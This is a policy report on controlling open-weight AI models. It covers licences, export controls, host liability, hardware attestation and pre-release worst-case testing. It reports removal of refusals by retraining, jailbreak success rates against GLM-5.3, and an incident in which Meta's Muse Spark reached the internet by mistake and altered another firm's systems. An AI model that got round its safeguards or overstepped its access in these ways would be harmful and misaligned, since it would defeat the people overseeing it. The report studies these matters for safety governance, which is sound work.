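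A developer can try to control hosts through its licence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. The clause is surely a way to make money from a free model, as Sharma argues, but the same kind of clause could require hosts to run a classifier or check customers' identities. It would bind large hosts with a reputation and assets to protect, but Moonshot's clause does not cover small hosts or people running private copies.

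### What can export controls reach?

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends particular goods, software or technology to foreign customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights. It argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints, where a government can act on a few companies instead of every user. It begins with a case in which Anthropic was the chokepoint, the June directive that treated access to a hosted model as an export.

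The most effective place to control open weights is at the developer, before release, but the United States has so far imposed no controls there. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the whole rule in May. An American export control would also not cover the weights that most concern Washington, because those are imports, published by Chinese developers and downloaded by Americans.

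China could use this chokepoint itself. Sharma mentions reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks China wants to show that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. Export controls could stop the next release, but users would keep the models they already have. Losing later releases might still be enough to hurt them, since Sharma argues that countries using Chinese models depend more on getting better weights later than on the ones they have.

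Governments can also restrict access to chips. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules limiting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, to make it harder for China to train its best models, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Previously, a Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in a data centre elsewhere in Asia instead of importing them. The rules may slow the development of future open-weight models, but they will have much less effect on the use of existing ones, because running a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train it.

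According to Gomes, the US Department of Justice broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. A developer training a frontier model would want many more, but someone who only wanted to run a trillion-weight model could manage with fewer than ten.

An article in Just Security raises two further objections to applying export controls to the models themselves. It argues that developers would have to check who their customers are, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home. The second objection is hard to answer because export law concerns foreign recipients, so it doesn't apply to an American who downloads an American model to commit a crime in the United States.

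### The plan to make hosts liable

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 20 July, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that US officials were again considering a ban on Chinese models because of cybersecurity concerns, and that downloadable weights could make it nearly impossible to enforce. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July.

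Sharma describes two measures the administration was reportedly considering. One was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that mainly limits what American companies can supply to a foreign firm. The other was an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

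Host liability is attractive to a government that can't recall a file, because there are far fewer hosts than users, and the big hosts are American, easy to identify and rich enough to pay damages. Sharma's account doesn't specify whether a host would have been liable simply for offering a Chinese model or only for harm the model caused. If hosting alone was enough, most large companies would probably have dropped the models, whatever safeguards they had added.

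That could have made some use less safe. A company using Kimi through a managed service with a filter and logs could have downloaded the weights and run them on its own machines without either, or turned to a host in another country. Gomes argues more generally that restrictions push people from places where someone can audit them to places where nobody can, but his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. This shows that employees ignore their employers' bans, but not that companies would break or evade a federal order. The smuggling cases support him better, though they concern chips.

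The order had not appeared by mid-November. On 28 August the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models despite the industry's objections, according to Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*. On 18 November Reuters reported that officials had "stopped short of restricting" or punishing Chinese AI companies. They were instead discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, describes the rule as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. That suggests the administration has set host liability aside, at least for now, though it doesn't seem to have publicly ruled it out. It was unclear whether the disclosure rule had much support.

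The government has gone further with its own computers. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products and other companies' services that use the model, and barred agencies from buying them. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the department feared sensitive data would reach China. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing, and doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful.

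Purchasing rules are easier to enforce because a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to comply. But the agency still has to know which model a product is built on. Cursor, a programming tool, based its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A buyer who saw only the name would not know where the weights came from, so the rule depends on suppliers disclosing this honestly. The rule also protects only the government, since private citizens can still download DeepSeek.

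### How a chip could keep the harness attached

All of these controls act on companies that host or run the weights. Hardware could in principle provide a stronger control by making the weights unusable without the surrounding safeguards.

Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, wants a hospital to run it on the hospital's own machines with the classifier always on. The developer first encrypts the weights, so the file is useless without a secret key, K. The hospital can store the encrypted file and copy it freely.

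To run Larch, the hospital's computer loads the serving software, including the classifier, into a protected area of the chip called a trusted execution environment. Neither the rest of the machine nor the hospital's administrators can read or change what is inside. The chip then computes a fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character of the loaded software. It signs the fingerprint with its own private key, which never leaves the chip, and sends the result to the developer. This is attestation, a cryptographic proof that a given chip is running given software.

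The developer's server sends K only if the report passes three checks:

release K if Valid(s) and n′ = n and h ∈ A

Here s is the chip's signature, and Valid(s) means the signature came from a genuine chip of an approved type. The server chose a random number n for this request, and n′ is the number in the chip's reply, so a match proves the reply is not a recording of an old one. The software's fingerprint is h, and A is the list of fingerprints the developer has approved. If all three checks succeed, the server encrypts K so that only the protected area can read it. The chip then decrypts the weights in that area, and every request and answer must pass through the classifier.

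If the hospital deletes the classifier and restarts, the fingerprint changes and the server withholds the key. The developer can also withdraw an old version of the software by removing its fingerprint from the list, which takes effect the next time the chip requests a key. So the developer would regain much of the control it has on its own service, without having to see the hospital's prompts.

The arrangement protects the classifier from removal, but it doesn't prevent evasion or distillation. A flaw in the approved software might also leak the weights, and after a single leak the thief could publish a decrypted copy.

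### What exists today

Cloud companies already sell much of this technology as confidential computing, mainly to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company. The same components can protect a developer's weights from the customer. Large models are harder to protect because a trillion-weight model, for example, must be spread over several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that confidential computing could not yet cover a task spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this.

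Ordinary processors have had protected areas for longer than GPUs, but they run models slowly. Gomes cites a 2025 test in which a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights produced about 26 tokens per second inside a protected area on an Intel processor, and about 10 without protection. Encryption normally slows a computer down, so the two setups probably differed in other ways too. Across models of different sizes, GPUs were on average 12 times as fast as ordinary processors. Gomes concludes that this protection is practical now for small models but not for frontier ones.

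Researchers have also built prototypes that split a model's calculations between a protected area of a device and an unprotected GPU. One of them, DistilLock, keeps a company's model secret on a user's own device by scrambling most of the calculation before passing it to the GPU, while the protected area handles only light tasks. This would let a customer use a large model to adapt a small one without seeing the large one's weights. With such designs, a developer could protect weights on machines it doesn't own without waiting for new chips, though a user who has the device can spend as long as they like trying to break the protection.

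### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are meant to solve this problem of physical access. The proposal comes from a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt outgoing data, sign statements about what the AI chip has done, and enforce rules. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the deletion of its secret keys, and the device could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

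The device could also require regular updates. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, after three months without an update, the guarantee processor would stop the chip from working until the owner installed the latest rules. Depending on the design, the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments acting together could change the rules. If a group of governments controlled the rules, even a powerful state could not remove one from its own chips without the others' agreement, though it could build different chips.

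The FlexHEG use most relevant to model safeguards is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A model trained on FlexHEG chips could leave them only in encrypted form. Only approved FlexHEG devices could decrypt it, and they would run it with the required safeguards without revealing the weights. The developer could also make access irrevocable, so that nobody could switch the model off. This might appeal to customers who saw Fable disappear overnight in June, but the developer would lose its best remedy if the safeguards proved inadequate.

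None of these devices is in use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect the work to take several years. They warn that early versions may have to be less secure or support only simple rules. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building the parts into new chips, adding them to existing ones, changing only the chips' built-in software, or using a server's network card as the guarantee processor. Early systems might rely on locks, seals and cameras.

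The politics have also become less favourable since they wrote. They expected American export controls to create much of the demand, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have required strong protection for controlled weights in some foreign data centres. The government withdrew that rule a month after they wrote. Companies still want to protect their own weights from theft, which may be enough to produce better confidential computing, but this gives them less reason to install a device that lets governments set rules for their chips.

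Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a safeguard can't detect a user's intent also applies to sealed hardware. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a FlexHEG chip could not detect whether someone searching for software flaws planned to repair or exploit them.

### Weights that are already public

Gomes sees hardware as a way to keep open weights while making them safer. He wants new AI chips to keep a signed record of any training run above a set amount of computing, tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them freely, and report regularly to an authority. Chips that failed to report would run at reduced performance.

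The first rule would probably miss the removal of refusals. Gomes criticises European law for setting thresholds far too high to catch it, since it takes very little computing. His own threshold would be lower, but retraining a model for a few minutes on one chip looks like thousands of harmless jobs. A threshold low enough to cover such retraining would also cover a large share of ordinary work, and the records would show that training took place but not what it was for.

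The second rule conflicts with publication. A developer must keep the weights encrypted to tie a model to approved machines. The user then has the file locally but can't inspect the weights, and can change them only in ways the approved software allows. This may suit the hospital, which gets privacy and a classifier its staff can't switch off. But it is not an open-weight model in the sense that researchers and small companies value, and Petrie and colleagues describe the result as black-box access.

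Any chip that can do the arithmetic can run weights that a developer has published unencrypted, because no decryption key is needed. A new chip could in theory be designed to block particular models, but it would have to identify them first, and compressing, merging or retraining a model changes its weights. A chip could instead run only approved models, but that would stop people from using models they had built themselves. Neither restriction would affect existing chips.

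Gomes replies that a regulation doesn't have to cover everything at once. Countries phased out leaded petrol over many years while new cars met a stricter standard, and he expects the share of uncontrolled chips to fall similarly. A gradual phase-out works for the newest models if they need chips that don't exist yet, but it does little for models people can already download, because those run on chips people already own. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only the models that need the most computing power, and that determined people will always find some chips without it.

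### A business, an amateur and a well-funded group

The same controls have very different effects on a software company that wants to use an open-weight model in a product, an amateur with an ordinary computer who wants help with a crime, and a criminal group or hostile government with money and technical staff.

| | The business | The amateur | The well-funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository gates and removals | Complies and gives its real name | Meets them, but can look for a mirror | Gets a copy elsewhere or strips one itself |
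| A cloud host's filter | Meets it unless it opts out or rents bare machines | Meets it only for models too large for a home computer | Avoids it by running its own copy |
| Export and purchasing rules | Complies, especially if it sells to the government | Rarely encounters them | May have trouble buying chips, but needs few to run a model |
| Hardware that ties weights to safeguards (not yet available for the largest models) | Meets it when it uses an encrypted model | Chooses an unencrypted model | Chooses an unencrypted model or tries to break the device |

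The business is subject to nearly all of these controls, though it is the least likely of the three to cause deliberate harm. The controls are still useful to it, because a host's filter can catch misuse by the business's own customers, and attestation can prove to a hospital or bank that the safeguards are running.

Hosts have the most influence over amateurs, at least while the best open-weight models are too big for a home computer. To use one of those models, amateurs need either an account with a host, which may filter and log their requests, or the skill to run a rented machine. For smaller models, the repository is the only company that can restrict them, and it currently offers thousands of copies with the safety controls removed.

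The well-funded group can avoid both the repository and the host. Chip controls may raise the cost of training its own model, but they hardly affect its use of a model that someone else has published. Encrypted weights would be a real obstacle if the developer had never released the same model openly and no comparable model was available unencrypted.

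## What should be settled before the weights are released?

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded the weights. Until then, it can delay the release, retrain the model, offer it only through its own service or keep it closed permanently. It should use that time to find out what the model could do for someone who has removed its safeguards, and how much of that help people can already get elsewhere.

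OpenAI tried to answer both questions for gpt-oss in 2025. Testers have published a good deal about how the more capable open-weight models of 2026 respond to requests, but much less about what those models could do after someone retrains them.

### Why test a stripped model?

Developers normally test the version they plan to offer. This is sensible for a closed model, because customers will use that version with the provider's filters around it. Developers of some earlier open-weight models did much the same and reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker won't use the version they tested.

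A model's low score on a test of dangerous knowledge can reflect refusals rather than ignorance. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the researchers retrained it to comply and to do better at biology, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

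The problem seems to get worse as models grow. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety group Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, cites evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between an intact model and one with its refusals removed widens with size. This is expected, because a larger model can do more once its refusals are gone.

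Worst-case testing directly measures what a model can do once its safeguards are removed. The developer retrains a private copy of its model to stop refusing, then trains it further to be as good as possible at a dangerous task. It gives the copy suitable tools, such as a web browser, and compares the results with those of other models and human experts. Concordia AI and Z.ai call this a necessary step before an open release. The result is only an estimate, because a more skilled or better-funded attacker might get better performance from the same weights.

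### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, access to specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. A group that could train one would have less to gain from OpenAI's weights.

The researchers tested biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because they thought gpt-oss was far below a worrying level. They used OpenAI's best training methods to reduce refusals almost to zero while keeping the model's general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with the use of a web browser, and another on practice hacking challenges.

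The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3, it should be below that level too.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On four other tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

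Retraining barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or misusing its tools, which training on hacking did little to fix.

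Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological help available but would not increase it significantly. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish the weights.

### How far can the result be trusted?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss more strictly than the other open models in the comparison, which it did not retrain. Those models' scores therefore understate what an attacker could get from them. This makes it more believable that gpt-oss added little risk, but it also means open models as a group were probably more dangerous than the scores suggest.

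Other weaknesses in the testing make gpt-oss look safer than it may be. The researchers used basic tools and fairly small training datasets. They also did not restore the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, which a serious attacker might try to do. Restoring it may not have made much difference, though. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced this way.

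An attacker can also try again, so even a worst-case score needs some assumption about the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Somebody searching public code for flaws on a private machine could keep trying after hundreds of failures, but somebody attacking a live network would probably attract attention long before the 367th attempt.

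*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, objects that OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss by comparing it with the models available at the time, using thresholds from its own framework and without outside oversight. SecureBio helped with some of the tests and other groups gave feedback, but none of them could have stopped the release. OpenAI did, however, publish tests that outsiders could criticise. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it to be harmful before release.

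### The tests of 2026

Governments have taken over some of the testing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted service. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due for release.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model but well behind the best American models. In one test, models had to exploit known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the best models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,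 Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so the institutes' hacking tests already came close to testing a model without refusals. But the institutes report no retraining, and the hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run. Retraining hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, so perhaps they missed little there. They did not test biology, though, where retraining changed the gpt-oss results most. Along with the weights, Moonshot released tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. These tools should make it easier for others to get the most out of the model.

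The timing was worse for GLM-5.2. Z.ai published it on 16 June, and CAISI didn't finish its assessment until 8 July. The assessment could still warn defenders, but it came too late to influence the decision to publish.

Z.ai was more careful with its next model. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed further hardening. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Before that, approved security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and then other users got hosted access. On the same browser test, Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% and GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, which gives some idea of why it held back the weights.

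The delay gave those partners an early look at the model but does not seem to have produced safeguards that work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, so an independent result is useful. The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it set. Both results concern how the model responds to requests before anyone has retrained it. The framework that Z.ai helped to write presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of caution, but its account of the release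 does not mention a worst-case test.

### What does a release add?

An alarming worst-case score isn't enough to decide whether to publish the weights, because keeping a model closed protects nobody if criminals can already get the same help from other models. Developers estimate marginal risk, the extra risk that a release creates over what people could do without it, by comparing the model with its safeguards removed to the tools already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

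The answer depends heavily on which tools count as available. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to stand in for what an attacker might get from a closed model. That is reasonable if people can easily get round a closed model's safeguards, but much less so for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to approved customers. An open-weight model with the same skills would greatly expand what criminals can use, even though it would not advance the state of the art. The fair comparison for such a model is with what an attacker can actually get, including the weaker answers that Fable's classifiers let through.

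Price also matters, and a comparison of test scores alone would miss it. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was a weaker attacker, but somebody could run it about 70 times for the cost of one attempt with Opus.

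Judging each release only against the last one also misses how small increases add up. Suppose every developer may publish a model up to 5% more capable than the best one already public. No single release looks dangerous, but after ten of them the best public model could be 63% more capable than at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well.

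Concordia AI and Z.ai try to combine the two. They recommend weighing four things: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-equipped attacker could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer then publishes the model, restricts or stages its release, or suspends the release. They argue that the danger threshold should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer has fewer ways to limit the damage later. But they leave the weighing to the developer's judgement, so two companies could follow the same steps for the same model and reach opposite decisions. Özcan and colleagues made much the same complaint about OpenAI.

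### How much time does a closed model buy?

If a company offers a model with a dangerous skill only through its own service, defenders have until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same skill to prepare. UK AISI and CAISI have estimated this lag by identifying which closed models each open model matched. The figure below for overall ability comes from CAISI, and the others come from UK AISI.

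| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | None (it did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

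UK AISI estimates that open models currently lag by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for the open models it tested from most of 2025. The upper figure is less certain because it is based on only a few simulated networks. DeepSeek's result on the network attack falls outside the range, so the estimate describes the best open model. UK AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably overestimates the lag slightly.

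Later models fit the shorter end. The Straits Times reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and more likely six. He added that because models now improve faster, a six-month lag is a bigger difference in ability than it used to be.

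GLM-5.3 is the best example so far of an open-weight model roughly matching one that had been restricted for safety. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted access because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. In Anthropic's own later tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. GLM-5.3's weights had been public since late August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. It had not caught up with the frontier, which had advanced in the meantime. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and slightly different assessment.

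Defenders did use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's approved partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. But somebody then has to repair each flaw, and everyone who uses the software has to install the repair. A few months may be enough for a well-run bank but not for a small hospital with old machines.

A few months would help far less in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in a statement on the company's website that a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but defending against that weapon would take years even in the best case.

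A company that withholds its weights delays the release of an open equivalent only until a rival publishes one, so a company with several close rivals may give defenders just a few extra weeks. Selling access to the closed model may shorten the delay further by making distillation possible. Amodei argues that distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. It is uncertain how much distillation helped with Kimi K3, though thezvi thinks it is clearly part of the explanation but far from all of it.

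### The case for open release

The strongest defence of open weights in 2026 came from companies that use, build or profit from them. The July letter from Nvidia and more than 230 others, described in the previous section, followed Kimi K3's debut and talk in Washington of restricting Chinese models. Google and OpenAI signed after initially holding back, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports, but Anthropic did not sign.

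Amodei says the letter argues that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he agrees with those points. The letter also argues that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Some evidence supports this. Hugging Face's investigators used an open-weight model in July when closed ones refused to help. Researchers also need weights they can study and modify. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

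Amodei objects that nobody knows in advance whom a new capability will help more. The letter's claim is fairly plausible for hacking, because software defenders can repair a flaw once they find it. It is hard to see how the claim could hold for a pandemic virus, for the reason Amodei gives. Nvidia's enthusiasm is partly explained by the fact that it sells the chips people need to run open models, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

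### Testing without a ban

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Smaller developers would be exempt, and models without dangerous abilities could still be published. He opposes a ban on open weights. He argues that a rule against American companies using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also thinks new training methods might make open models safer, and mentions the modular approach described in the third section.

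David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, has accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Heavy testing requirements could favour companies with large legal and safety departments. Amodei's exemption would protect small developers only while their models stay weak. A company like Moonshot would have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic with far less money.

A bigger difficulty is that the tests are only advisory unless the government can stop a developer from releasing a model that fails, which amounts to banning that model. Amodei presumably accepts this, since he objects to banning open weights as a category, not to stopping a particular dangerous release, but his statement doesn't say so explicitly. He does acknowledge that the tests would have to be global and would need China's agreement.

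The tests would also need to suit open weights. Testing models only as their developers ship them would miss what someone could do with an open model by modifying it, even if open and closed models took the same test. Testers could instead retrain an open model before measuring it against the same danger threshold as a closed one. The United States had not settled such details in July, when, according to Axios, it had no detailed safety standards even for American models. Some legislatures have made testing compulsory, as the next section explains.

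### Should removable safeguards count?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they later publish a model's weights. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he rejects the idea that safeguards on open models are pointless because people can remove them, noting that people can also strip a closed model's safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning.

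His best example is an accident during a security test, when Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a set-up mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If version 1.2 has the same tendency, it can cause the same accident for a customer who leaves its safeguards in place, as most customers do. Testing and correcting the unmodified version would help these customers.

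The argument is weaker against deliberate misuse. The provider of a closed model has some chance of stopping either method, whereas anyone can download an open model whose safeguards somebody else has already removed. MacCarthy is right that developers should still build safeguards in, but a regulator would also need the worst-case test, because testing only the safeguards would teach it little about what the people it worries about most could do.

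MacCarthy was responding to a new American review programme, in which companies voluntarily submit capable models to the government. He doubts that it's voluntary, because a company that refuses could face export controls or other penalties. In August he wrote that it "apparently excludes open weight models", partly because of lobbying by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. This is tentative because the administration has disclosed so little about the programme, which may also have changed since. If the exclusion still stands, the programme doesn't review open-weight models, even though nobody can reverse their release.

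The government still assesses open models despite the exclusion. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, nearly three weeks after the weights came out, but a report after release serves a different purpose from a review before it. MacCarthy also argues that the exclusion weakens the United States' position with China, because the United States could otherwise require models to pass a review for access to its market.

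### When should a government block a release?

Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion column from the week after Kimi K3's debut, doubts that restrictions can work. It calls enforcement of a ban futile and recommends preparing for a world in which anyone can download a powerful model without safeguards. This is close to what the previous section found for weights already in circulation. Before publication, though, one company has the weights, and a government with authority over that company can stop the release. Delaying a release is also one of the few ways to gain more time to prepare.

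*Responsibility follows control* takes a position between the two. Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, would normally allow publication and give each party duties that match what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, hosts for showing where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it, product builders for what the model may access, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol have separate obligations.

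He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that two conditions are met. First, the release must make catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or something comparable and not ordinary fraud, much easier than it is with closed models and other existing tools. Second, blocking the release must meaningfully reduce the danger and not just move access to another country or website. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would.

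The first condition is a form of marginal risk, so assessing it requires the evidence that most developers don't publish. A government can hardly show that a model stripped of its safety controls would make a catastrophe much easier if nobody has stripped the model and tested it. Because the government bears the burden of proof, a developer could even benefit from not testing. Buytaert's proposal gives developers a duty to test, but it works only if that duty includes worst-case tests and applies before the decision.

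The second condition would be very hard to meet if any equivalent model elsewhere counted against a block, because with a lag of four to seven months, somebody will usually publish a similar model soon. A better test is what defenders could do in the time a block would gain. In four months they might repair thousands of software flaws, but they would achieve little against a new virus unless the government could keep extending the block and other countries did the same.

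Based on the public evidence, GLM-5.3 would probably have passed Buytaert's test and been published. It made serious hacking easier, but three completed attacks in Irregular's simulations fall far short of mass casualties. The US government could not have stopped the release in any case, because the company that held the weights was in Beijing.

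## What do statutes require when a model can be modified?

As of December 2026, European and Californian law impose duties on the developers of the most capable models, including models with public weights. Someone who strips a model's refusals on a rented chip is very unlikely to have those duties, because coverage depends mainly on how much computing went into training. An EU ban that took effect on 2 December targets harmful systems and uses more directly, but it covers only child sexual abuse material and sexual material depicting real people without their consent.

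### The developer's duties in Europe

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties for models on the provider. The provider is the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it on the EU market under its own name. It can be based anywhere and can offer the model for free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository for download puts it on the market, and the provider is the developer that uploads it, not the repository.

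The rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the guidelines' rough test, a model qualifies if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists a provider's basic duties, none of which requires a model to refuse anything. A provider must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, and appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

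Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models with equivalent abilities or impact. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. It must also test the model, including with attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

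A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, but it can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. This rule is sensible for open weights, because somebody who downloads the file might remove the safeguards within minutes. Safeguards still count towards the separate duty to reduce risk.

Some of the stricter duties fit open weights badly. The provider has to keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as people use the model, but it can't see or update private copies. Protecting the weights from theft is also pointless once anyone can download them. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives providers a straightforward way to show they comply. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the code acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, and encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings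 to businesses that build on the model.

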